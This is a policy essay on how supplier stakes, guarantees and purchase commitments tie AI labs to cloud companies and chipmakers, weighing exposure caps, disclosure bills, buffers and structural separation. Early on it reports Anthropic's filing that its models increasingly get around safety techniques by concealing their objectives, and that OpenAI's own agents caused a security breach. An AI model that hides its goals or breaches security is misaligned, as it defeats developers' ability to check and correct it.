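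Anthropic explains in its listing document what this means for growth: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company's ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result". So Anthropic may need more time to check its models just when its contracts require it to sell more.

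*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the capital behind the labs "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down. It offers no case in which contracts prevented a lab from slowing, and two labs have shown that some slowing is possible. Altman said that a security breach by OpenAI's own agents had forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

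Anthropic delayed its own training without such an emergency. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The month before, Mowshowitz had read the listing document as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay counts against that reading.

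Forecasters think the delay will do very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to study a related step, a waiting period before a lab may use a new AI model in its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

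| Step | What it would delay | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
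| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two estimates come from one model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. But the reason for the small number is convincing. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, using models only a little worse than the next one would be. Because this work keeps the chips busy, the main cost of the delay is six weeks of the extra sales the next model would have brought. If that model would have raised revenue by 30% from the recent rate of $68 billion a year, the delay would cost about $2.4 billion. Anthropic could afford that, since Mowshowitz puts its cash in October at $131 billion.

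A slowdown that made much difference would be harder to pay for. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would be short by $49 billion a year before it paid any staff, and the $131 billion would last less than three years. This estimate overstates the problem somewhat, since Anthropic can cancel some of the commitments and has raised more money by listing. But it also assumes that customers would stay with a lab whose models had stopped improving.

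A lab can still use its committed capacity during a slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several ways to slow a lab, including a pause in which all its computing serves customers. Another option would reserve minimum shares for customers and for published safety research, 70% and 25% in its example, and leave at most 5% for making models more capable. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so customers got about a fifth. To reach 70%, it would have to sell them about three and a half times as much computing, probably at lower prices. Moving the spare capacity to safety research instead would be better for safety but would bring in no money.

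There is some documentary evidence, mainly the company's own risk factors, that purchase commitments discourage slowing down. The argument that they prevent it rests on reasoning, which is persuasive for a pause of several years but weak for one of six weeks. A cap would reduce these commitments only if it counted them, so a cap on shareholdings alone would leave them in place.

### When a lab matters too much to stop

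If a regulator found a lab's model dangerous and ordered its withdrawal, the share prices of the lab and its suppliers would fall, and some data-centre debts might go unpaid. A finance ministry could then have strong reasons to oppose the order. The Bank of England notes that AI investment has supported global growth, and that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to future shocks. A government that could not easily afford a rescue would have more reason to oppose an order that might make one necessary.

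Labs might also take less care if they expected help. Economists call this charity hazard, in which people buy too little insurance because they expect to be rescued after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two conditions for it in frontier AI. A catastrophe must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the industry must seem important enough to the economy or national security for the government to prop it up. On the first condition, Anthropic's own filing warns, according to Nolan, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The financial ties make the second condition more likely, because more companies and savers would lose money if a lab closed. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that if a disaster is likely to turn the public against AI, the labs have less reason to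 expect a rescue.

There is no documented case of a regulator sparing a lab because markets depended on it, and the US government has been willing to hurt one. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

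The government's decision to stop buying from Anthropic shows that a lab's size and famous shareholders do not protect it from the government. It is poor evidence on safety, because the government was punishing the lab for being too restrictive, and ending purchases is a much smaller step than making a lab switch off a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns against assuming that government and safety goals match, citing changes in US policy such as the revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI. It also describes the more familiar danger that companies in a concentrated industry will lobby their regulator, hire its former staff and help write its rules.

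A cap on suppliers' stakes could make this problem slightly worse. The shares that Amazon and Google sold would go largely to funds that hold ordinary people's savings, and a government may find it harder to impose losses on voters' pensions than on Amazon. Most of the economy's dependence on AI comes from spending on data centres, which the cap would not limit.

### The cloud as a checkpoint

Governments may want cloud companies to help enforce rules on AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that the company providing it is bound to notice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check that customers' activities match what they report, and restrict or cut off computing for those that break the rules. Banks already do something similar against money laundering,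 and airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

Much of this needs only information that cloud companies already collect for billing. They can calculate the most computing a customer could have used by multiplying the number of chips rented by their speed and the rental time. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, so very few customers could attempt it. Patterns of network traffic and chip use can help show whether a customer is training a model or serving one. Confirming which data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would normally require access to its code. Chips with secure processing areas may one day let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else.

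The proposal depends on the cloud company being willing to report a very large customer. Heim and colleagues write that a provider and a lab with close financial links have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggest prudential rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and limits on the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. Theirs is one of the few safety arguments that lead directly to bank-style regulation, although they do not propose a percentage limit.

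Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows how much shares add to the conflict. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average nearly $12 billion a year, so a three-month suspension of service would cost Amazon about $3 billion in sales. If news of a violation cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its stake. A 25% cap would still leave Amazon with shares worth roughly $97 billion to $131 billion, and the same fall would cost it $10 billion to $13 billion. A cap designed for solvency would therefore remove only part of the conflict. Barring providers from owning shares in the labs they monitor would remove much more, though a provider would still not want to lose the customer.

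A shareholder also has some reason to be vigilant. If a model caused a disaster that destroyed the lab, Amazon would lose its whole stake, while a supplier without shares would lose only the lab's orders. But Amazon could lose no more than its stake, however much the disaster harmed other people. A shareholder would probably want to prevent a visible catastrophe, but also to keep a violation that might never do harm out of the news.

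The ownership and contracts are documented, but the conflict of interest is inferred from them. No public case shows a cloud company covering up for a lab it part-owns. There has been little opportunity, because the 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to report only on foreign customers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cutting the ties would not help with Google or Meta, which train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would extend the rules to internal computing for this reason, but a company that reports on itself has an even larger conflict of interest than Amazon would in reporting on a lab it part-owns.

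Using many suppliers also makes a lab harder for cloud providers to monitor or stop. Anthropic buys computing from at least half a dozen companies, so none of them sees everything it does, and no single supplier could stop it by cutting it off. Heim and colleagues anticipate that a lab could split a training run across several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They suggest monitoring the computing speed available to a customer as well as its total usage, and letting providers share information. A lab that depended on one cloud would be much easier to monitor, but that cloud could also put pressure on the lab more easily.

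### Other sources of money

If limits reduced how much suppliers could invest, labs would turn to other investors, some of whom face less public scrutiny. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are already important investors in the labs. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round of February 2026, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended taking money from Gulf states but conceded that it would probably enrich dictators.

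Replacing Amazon with a foreign government as a large investor in Anthropic could plausibly be worse for safety. Amazon must publish accounts and answer to US courts, whereas a state fund may want access to the technology more than it wants profit. But Amazon did not disclose in its accounts what share of Anthropic it owned, so having a listed supplier as an investor adds less openness than it might seem to. Anthropic can also now sell shares to the public, which makes it less likely than OpenAI to replace its suppliers' money with state money. Nobody has estimated how much of the suppliers' money sovereign funds would replace.

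Private credit could make it harder for a lab to slow down. Unlike shareholders, lenders must be paid interest every quarter, and they usually set financial conditions, such as a minimum level of cash or earnings. A lab that delayed a model might break one of those conditions and have to renegotiate its debt while dealing with a safety problem. The Bank of England counts private credit among the financial system's existing vulnerabilities. No frontier lab is known to have broken its loan terms because of a safety delay, so the effect on labs is also a prediction.

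### Investors as a check, and a small number of labs

Some people hope that large listed investors will restrain a lab, but there is no public record of any investor delaying a release by tying its money to a safety test. An investor could make its next instalment depend on an independent test, much as Google has tied some of its money to revenue targets. Large investors also have reputations to protect and staff who understand the technology, and the FTC found that some investors had the right to consult a lab's managers or to get advance notice of important decisions. In 2023, however, Microsoft used its influence to help restore OpenAI's chief executive after he was removed by the directors whose job was to restrain OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that capital "can price the risk, but more often prices the speed". They would ask an investment fund the same questions as a lab,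 beginning with who has the power to say no.

Another argument against limits is that regulators can watch a few companies more easily than many. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms build frontier models, the government can follow their work without a large increase in capacity. This seems right, but it is not an argument for financial ties, because the number of labs depends mainly on how much it costs to train a model.

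Without suppliers' money, some of today's labs might not survive on their own. If a cap on these ties led a lab to sell itself to a richer company, regulators would have fewer companies to watch but might learn less about them. Anthropic published about 94 pages of risk factors because it was selling shares to the public. Google's lab, DeepMind, publishes research and safety reports but has no investors of its own to warn, so it has never had to publish a comparable document. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds that expensive rules can entrench the largest labs, because only they can afford to comply.

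### Racing without the stakes

Labs would compete hard even if no supplier owned a share in them. Google and Meta fund their models from their own profits and are still racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom" on safety and does not single out any investor. He said in an earlier interview that trillions of dollars of capital opposed even a slight slowdown, but most of that money belongs to shareholders in technology companies, not to suppliers as such. A slowdown by one company may not help much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions.

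Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two labs would each earn $8 billion if both slowed down and $5 billion if both raced. If only one raced, it would earn $10 billion and the other $2 billion. Each lab earns more by racing in either case, so both race and earn $5 billion instead of $8 billion. A shareholder in only one lab also gains if that lab races.

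A supplier with shares in both labs is in a different position. The table shows what it would earn from owning 10% of each, first from the shares alone and then with another $1 billion in chip profit from each lab that races.

| | Both slow down | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labs' total profit | $16 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| Supplier's profit from shares | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
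| Supplier's profit from shares and chips | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.0 billion |

The supplier's shares alone would lead it to prefer that both labs slow down. Competition authorities object to shareholdings in rival companies because they weaken rivalry, but here weaker rivalry would be safer. The supplier's chip sales give it the opposite preference, and with these invented numbers they easily outweigh the shares. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell computing or chips that both labs use, though outsiders don't know how they weigh these two interests. A cap that made them give up their shares but didn't limit their computing and chip sales would reduce their interest in a joint slowdown and leave their interest in a continued race unchanged.

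## Who could impose a limit, and the alternatives

No American regulator can currently cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic or Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI. The law that comes closest, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, covers only companies whose business is mainly financial. Regulators can limit what banks lend, demand better disclosure and challenge a stake that harms competition, but a cap on the stakes and guarantees of cloud companies and chipmakers would need an Act of Congress. Members of Congress and outside researchers have proposed several rules in 2026. Most would require only disclosure, and the strictest would make those companies give up their stakes altogether.

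### Existing powers in the United States

Congress has already extended a large-exposure cap to some non-banks through Dodd-Frank. The law created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can put a non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve must then limit the company's exposure to any one outside company to 25% of its capital.

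The AI suppliers fall outside it because of how the Act defines a financial company. Financial activities must account for at least 85% of the company's revenue or 85% of its assets. Nvidia's shares in other companies made up about 31% of its assets in July 2026, and nearly all its revenue comes from chips and related products. The Act lets the Council place an industrial company's financial activities under supervision if the company operates in a way that evades the law. But Nvidia invests in its customers to sell chips, so the Council would struggle to show evasion.

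A separate finance arm would be easier to reach. In 2013 the Council designated GE Capital, the lending business of the industrial group General Electric, which then sold most of its assets and got the designation lifted in 2016. The Council also designated three insurers, but a federal court threw out the MetLife designation, partly because the Council had not weighed the costs. The last designation ended in 2018. Private credit funds and some chip-leasing vehicles would probably meet the 85% test too, but the Council would have to show that a single fund's distress could threaten the whole financial system.

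The Council discussed non-bank designations, which need the Treasury secretary's vote, in July 2026, but it has shown little sign of alarm about AI. After its September meeting, the Treasury reported that the financial system "remains resilient", according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). At the same meeting, the banking agencies described their work to simplify supervision. Yet the Treasury had drafted a report warning of extensive risks to the economy if AI repeated the dotcom bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026).

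Bank supervisors could act sooner. Dodd-Frank lets the Federal Reserve lower the banks' 25% cap if it finds this necessary for financial stability. Supervisors can also set thresholds for lending to a whole industry. In 2006 they told banks to expect closer scrutiny once construction loans reached 100% of capital, or once all commercial property loans reached 300% after growing fast. A similar 100% threshold for AI would leave the average large bank plenty of room, since its commitments to three AI-linked industries were about 25% of Tier 1 capital in late 2025. But Federal Reserve officials have acknowledged that their data may miss banks' indirect exposure to AI, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026).

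The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, can require disclosure but cannot limit the size of a deal. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The SEC's earlier staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal on AI disclosure were not binding rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*), so any case would rest mainly on companies' general duty to tell investors about material facts.

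Existing accounting rules require a US company to disclose only customers that provide 10% or more of its revenue, and it need not name them. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average nearly $12 billion a year, which is under 2% of Amazon's 2025 revenue and about 9% of its cloud revenue, so Amazon could leave Anthropic out of this disclosure by either measure.

The SEC also enforces a limit on shareholdings. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a company normally becomes an investment company if securities such as minority stakes exceed 40% of its assets, excluding cash and government bonds. It must then follow much the same rules as a mutual fund. Yahoo registered as an investment company in 2017, after selling its internet business and keeping its stake in the Chinese retailer Alibaba. On its July balance sheet, Nvidia would have reached 40% if it held about $75 billion of cash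 and government bonds. But the Act measures assets at fair value, so Nvidia, worth $3.7 trillion, could argue that its own business makes up nearly all of its assets. The Act also exempts companies whose primary business is something other than investing in securities.

Under merger law, a court can order a company to sell a minority stake, as Du Pont had to with General Motors, but only if the stake may substantially lessen competition. It could not order a sale on the grounds that the investor was unable to absorb a loss on the stake. Antitrust agencies may not learn of a deal in advance, because US law requires notice of large purchases of voting shares, and Amazon and Google bought convertible notes and non-voting shares.

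Congress could pass a cap. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up provisions of the 1935 utility holding company law. The SEC carried out those break-ups, a programme much harsher than a cap.

### European rules on critical suppliers

The European Union and Britain already supervise some cloud companies, but they do so to prevent outages. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, financial supervisors identify the technology suppliers that banks and insurers could not easily replace. They named 19 in November 2025, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and fine any that do not cooperate. The daily fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that its Treasury selects.

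Neither regime limits what a cloud company may invest in or how much capital it must hold. The EU law does include a requirement similar to the connected-counterparty test, because a bank must consider the risk of relying on several closely connected suppliers. A bank that stores its records with Amazon and answers customers with Claude, bought through Amazon, would probably have to plan for both services failing at once. The bank must also plan how to leave a supplier it depends on. These rules would help European banks keep working if Anthropic collapsed, but they wouldn't reduce the losses of Amazon's shareholders or Anthropic's landlords.

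### Proposals to disclose and investigate

In a January 2026 letter, four Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith, asked the Treasury secretary, as chair of the Council, to investigate the risks of AI debt. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites the letter as a strong example in *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain*.

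Warren and Blumenthal followed it in June with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Office of Financial Research, a data office inside the Treasury, would have to order financial companies to report their debt and equity exposure to AI companies, from chipmakers to labs. For each loan, they would report the size, borrower, interest rate, length and collateral, as well as the borrower's other debts, including those off its balance sheet. The Council would publish a report within a year, with recommendations for regulators and Congress. If the office took the full 180 days to issue its order, it and the Council would have about six months to gather and analyse the data.

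The U.S. Senate's text of the bill leaves three gaps. First, only financial companies would have to report, so Nvidia would not have to list its guarantees or Amazon its shares. Second, a bank that had lent to the owner of a data centre would name the owner, but the bill's list of data does not require it to name the lab that pays the rent. The office could ask for the tenant's name under a clause covering any other information it needs, and doing so would make the bill much more useful. Third, financial companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure might be exempt. A $38 billion loan package spread evenly over 80 funds would put $475 million in each, so all of them could be exempt if they held no other AI assets.

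Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) supports the bill partly because private funds can engage in self-dealing. The reported interest rates might reveal some loans on favourable terms, but the bill's list of items to report does not include whether the lender and the borrower share an owner. Regulators would need that information first to apply a connected-party rule.

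In November 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Angela Alsobrooks, John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced the AUDIT AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would make non-financial listed companies identify the joint ventures, vehicles, leases and guarantees that finance their AI infrastructure. Companies with significant AI exposure would also report how much they depend on a few computing providers, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The SEC would have 180 days to write the rules, according to Faisal's *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026).

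The two bills would work best together, because a supervisor could then match a bank's loan to a vehicle with a chipmaker's guarantee of the same vehicle and find the lab behind both. Neither bill would require an unlisted lab such as OpenAI to report anything itself, although its suppliers might have to name it as a major counterparty. Both bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Warner told reporters that AI safety legislation comes first in the remaining weeks, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

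Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, proposes that each cloud provider publish the share of its cloud revenue that comes from companies in which it holds shares, debt or convertible notes. Lee thinks the SEC could require this by rule under its existing powers, which is plausible because the SEC already decides how companies must break down their results. The figure would be easy to misread, since a provider with a 0.1% stake in a customer would count all of that customer's spending. It would also omit Nvidia, which sells chips rather than cloud services, and all guarantees. A table listing each large customer, the stake in it and any guarantee for it would fix most of these problems, though the customers would object to publishing what they spend.

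Lee also worries that governments will mistake circular sales for real demand and subsidise data centres nobody needs. Lee proposes requiring the Commerce Department to commission an independent check on demand before paying out grants, much as federal agencies must already assess the environmental effects of their projects. Labs' customers now spend far more than when Lee wrote in April 2026, which weakens the claim that suppliers are manufacturing demand, but the check would still cost little compared with the grants. Lee also wants the Council to test how trouble at one cloud company, chipmaker or lab would affect the rest. The Council could do some of this with public filings, but it would need to see the contracts to do it well.

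AI Now wants federal agencies to investigate circular deals and say where a sound investment becomes fraudulent round-tripping, meaning sham trades that exist only to inflate results. In a clear example from the telecoms boom, Global Crossing and Qwest swapped network capacity and both booked revenue, although neither was paid. When Nvidia buys a lab's shares and sells it chips, the lab receives and uses the chips, so most AI deals would be lawful. An investigation might still find side agreements or inflated prices, and agencies need no new law to start one.

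In October, thirteen House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters took a different approach, with a resolution that opposes bailing out companies ruined by an AI crash and calls for helping workers and retirees instead (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). Investors who believed a promise of no bailouts would lend more carefully, which is part of the purpose of a cap. But lenders would probably discount the promise, because the resolution would not bind a later Congress and the Federal Reserve could still lend to markets as a whole in an emergency.

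### Bans and separation

The most severe proposals come from Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) urges Congress to ban circular equity finance, in which suppliers buy shares in their customers. Suppliers have long lent to their customers, but Ramzanali considers it new for them to buy shares in unprofitable ones on this scale. Under the ban, chip and cloud companies would pay their excess profits to shareholders, many of whom might reinvest the money in AI through diversified portfolios. One company's failure would then be less likely to bring down others.

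That argument is consistent with the cross-holding model. Its weakness is that Ramzanali's ban would still allow suppliers to lend to labs. A lab that replaced its suppliers' equity with loans from them would be more likely to fail in a slump.

The ban would also depend on a crash, because Ramzanali would impose it only if circular equity finance turned out to be a proximate cause of one. The reason for planning now is that Congress wrote Dodd-Frank in a hurry, and the largest American banks are bigger today than they were before 2008. Waiting for a crash would give lawmakers evidence and public support, but by then suppliers would probably have stopped investing, and labs short of cash might need them more than ever. It would also be hard to show how much of the damage came from supplier equity rather than from debt, lost orders and falling share prices.

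Ramzanali's larger plan, a "Glass-Steagall for AI", takes its name from the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks and made J. P. Morgan split in two. Companies that develop AI models, or software that uses or embeds AI, could not own data centres, energy plants, chip businesses or clouds. This is structural separation, a law that bars one company from owning businesses at two stages of a supply chain. Labs could still buy computing from cloud companies under ordinary contracts. Ramzanali gives these examples of what would have to change:

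| Company | What it would give up or split off |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Dozens of stakes in AI model and application companies |
| OpenAI | Its data-centre joint ventures, including Stargate, and its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud and its chip, energy, connectivity and data-centre businesses |
| Amazon | Its cloud business, which could not keep shares in Anthropic or OpenAI |
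| Microsoft | Azure, with its data centres, chips and energy businesses |
| SpaceX | Its merger with xAI, or else its plan for data centres in space |

Separation addresses the objection that a cap would spare companies that own their labs outright, because Google would have to choose between Gemini and its cloud. It also removes the conflict of interest that arises when a cloud company monitors a lab it partly owns.

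However, the definition would need to be narrower. Almost every large company now uses software with AI in it, so a supermarket chain with its own data centre could break the rule as written. Limiting the rule to companies that train frontier models would solve most of that problem. Separation could also leave each cloud company more exposed to its biggest customer. If a group with $400 billion of equity has $60 billion at stake with one lab, its exposure is 15% of equity. If it spun off the cloud business with $150 billion of that equity and all of the exposure, the new company's exposure would be 40%.

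The historical evidence for separation is mixed. Ramzanali credits IBM's 1969 decision to sell software separately from its machines with creating the modern software industry. But IBM kept owning both businesses. The government sued to break up the company and dropped the case 13 years later. Whether Glass-Steagall would have prevented the 2008 crisis is also disputed. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns collapsed even though they were investment banks without a large commercial bank attached.

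AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists narrower forms of separation. A law could bar cloud companies from the market for AI models, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. The second would end Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI without breaking up any company. AI Now also recommends that regulators examine partnerships more closely and write rules in advance against cloud companies favouring their own products. Such rules would address favouritism whether or not the cloud company owned shares in its customer.

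None of these bills and plans would set a percentage limit on a supplier's financial exposure to a lab, comparable to the banks' 25% rule. They range from seeking more information to imposing a complete ban.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Harm it addresses best | Main cost | Likely way round it | New US law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Investors and supervisors misjudging who would bear a loss | Reveals contracts to rivals | Splitting holdings to stay below reporting thresholds | Partly |
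| Tighter limits on banks | Bank failures | Dearer loans for data centres | Selling the loans to private credit funds | No |
| Buffers for suppliers | A guarantor that cannot pay | Idle cash or fewer buybacks | Promising to rent capacity instead of guaranteeing rent | Yes |
| Cap on exposure | One lab's failure sinking an investor | Less money for the largest labs | Swaps, and renting out chips instead of selling them | Yes |
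| Separation | Favouritism and conflicts of interest | Break-ups, and the loss of suppliers' money | Long exclusive contracts | Yes |

A buffer is the least discussed of these and may suit the suppliers better than a cap. It lets a company take a risk if the company holds enough capital against it. The Basel rules treat a bank's large stake in an industrial company this way. The part of the stake above 15% of the bank's capital gets a risk weight of 1,250%, which at the 8% minimum capital ratio means the bank must fund that part entirely with capital. Under that rule, based on its equity at the end of 2025, Amazon could have held about $62 billion of Anthropic on ordinary terms and would have had to set aside $99 billion of equity against the rest. That would have left more than $300 billion of equity for its other business, so it could have kept every share.

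Setting equity aside means nothing for industrial companies, because they have no minimum capital ratio. A cash reserve would avoid this problem. Neoclouds have put $712 million in escrow against the $3.5 billion of rent that Nvidia guarantees for them, or about 20%. If Nvidia had to hold the same proportion in cash or government bonds against its Ohio guarantee, the reserve would be $21 billion, less than it returned to shareholders in the quarter to October. The 20% is only a benchmark, since the escrow protects Nvidia and not the landlords. But a reserve of that size would make Nvidia better able to pay in a slump, at little cost to the project.

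The Federal Reserve could tighten bank limits without Congress. Israel's experience also suggests that restricting lenders can do more than restricting shareholdings. But more debt would end up with funds and life insurers, as happened with the Oracle loans. The Federal Reserve would have to count a bank's loans to those funds as exposure to the labs and tenants behind them, and it says its data may not allow that yet.

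A cap is better than a buffer when nobody trusts the estimate of the risk, because it limits the loss however unlikely the failure seemed. The case for a cap is strongest for a thinly capitalised supplier like Oracle and weakest for Nvidia or Amazon. Disclosure helps with every harm in the table but prevents none on its own. Lucent's investors, for example, knew about much of its lending to customers before the crash.

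### What a drafter would have to decide

Any limit has to say which companies it covers. A definition that named only cloud companies and chipmakers would miss SoftBank, which holds shares in OpenAI and whose energy arm will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. A safer definition would cover any company that, together with its affiliates, both finances a lab and receives more than a set amount from it each year, such as $1 billion. The limit could apply only to labs that spend at least $5 billion a year on computing, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic and leave out younger companies that need money from any willing investor.

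A limit meant to protect the investor's solvency should be set as a share of the investor's equity, and one meant to protect competition as a share of the lab. A 10% ceiling on ownership of a lab would require Amazon to sell 4.6% of Anthropic and Google to sell 3.4%, together worth about $88 billion at the listing price. It would not affect Nvidia, whose $30 billion investment in OpenAI was only about 3.5% of the lab at its spring valuation. Only an exposure cap that counted guarantees would constrain Nvidia, so a drafter who wants to protect both solvency and competition needs both limits.

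The definition of exposure will determine how easy the rule is to avoid. Korean groups replaced banned debt guarantees with total return swaps, and American suppliers have more tools. A chipmaker could promise to rent a neocloud's unsold capacity, guarantee the resale value of chips, give a customer a year to pay, or keep ownership of the chips and lease them out. With a lease, the chipmaker gets its chips back if the lab fails, but the other three arrangements can leave it with much the same loss as a debt guarantee. A rule could therefore count the most a supplier would lose if the lab stopped paying, regardless of the type of contract, and let the regulator add new arrangements to the list. This would need close supervision, and companies would complain, with some reason, that they could not tell in advance how much a deal would count toward their limit.

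A phase-in matters because forced sales could push down the price of the shares the rule covers. Amazon could avoid selling its excess Anthropic shares by distributing them to its own shareholders. Du Pont did this with its General Motors shares in stages between 1962 and 1965, after Congress passed a law easing the shareholders' tax bills. Amazon would not need to find buyers, although some recipients would sell. Without tax relief, it would owe nearly $8 billion in tax on each $40 billion of shares it distributed, because it paid so little for them. Three years, as Korea allowed in 1995, seems a reasonable phase-in if the government keeps to the schedule.

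Existing stakes raise a question of fairness as well as price. Letting companies keep what they have would protect Amazon's 14.6% while barring a rival from buying the same amount, which would harm competition. Making them sell at once would punish investors for backing a lab that succeeded. Regulation W takes a middle course by letting a bank over its ceiling keep what it has but not add to it. Under the same rule, an investor's percentage stake in a lab would shrink as the lab issued shares to others. This works well for limits on ownership percentages, but an investor might never get below a ceiling on exposure if the lab's value rose faster than its own equity.

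Foreign investors are the hardest group to cover. The United States can screen their purchases for national security risks, but it cannot easily measure a foreign supplier's total exposure or order it to hold more capital. A limit on American suppliers alone would give foreign ones an advantage in buying stakes. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring labs to refuse money from any supplier, American or foreign, that was over the limit. A large lab could not easily escape this rule by moving its headquarters, because most of its staff, customers and data centres would still be in the United States. An ownership limit would be simple to enforce this way, because a lab knows who holds its shares, but for a cap on exposure the lab would have to rely on figures from its suppliers.
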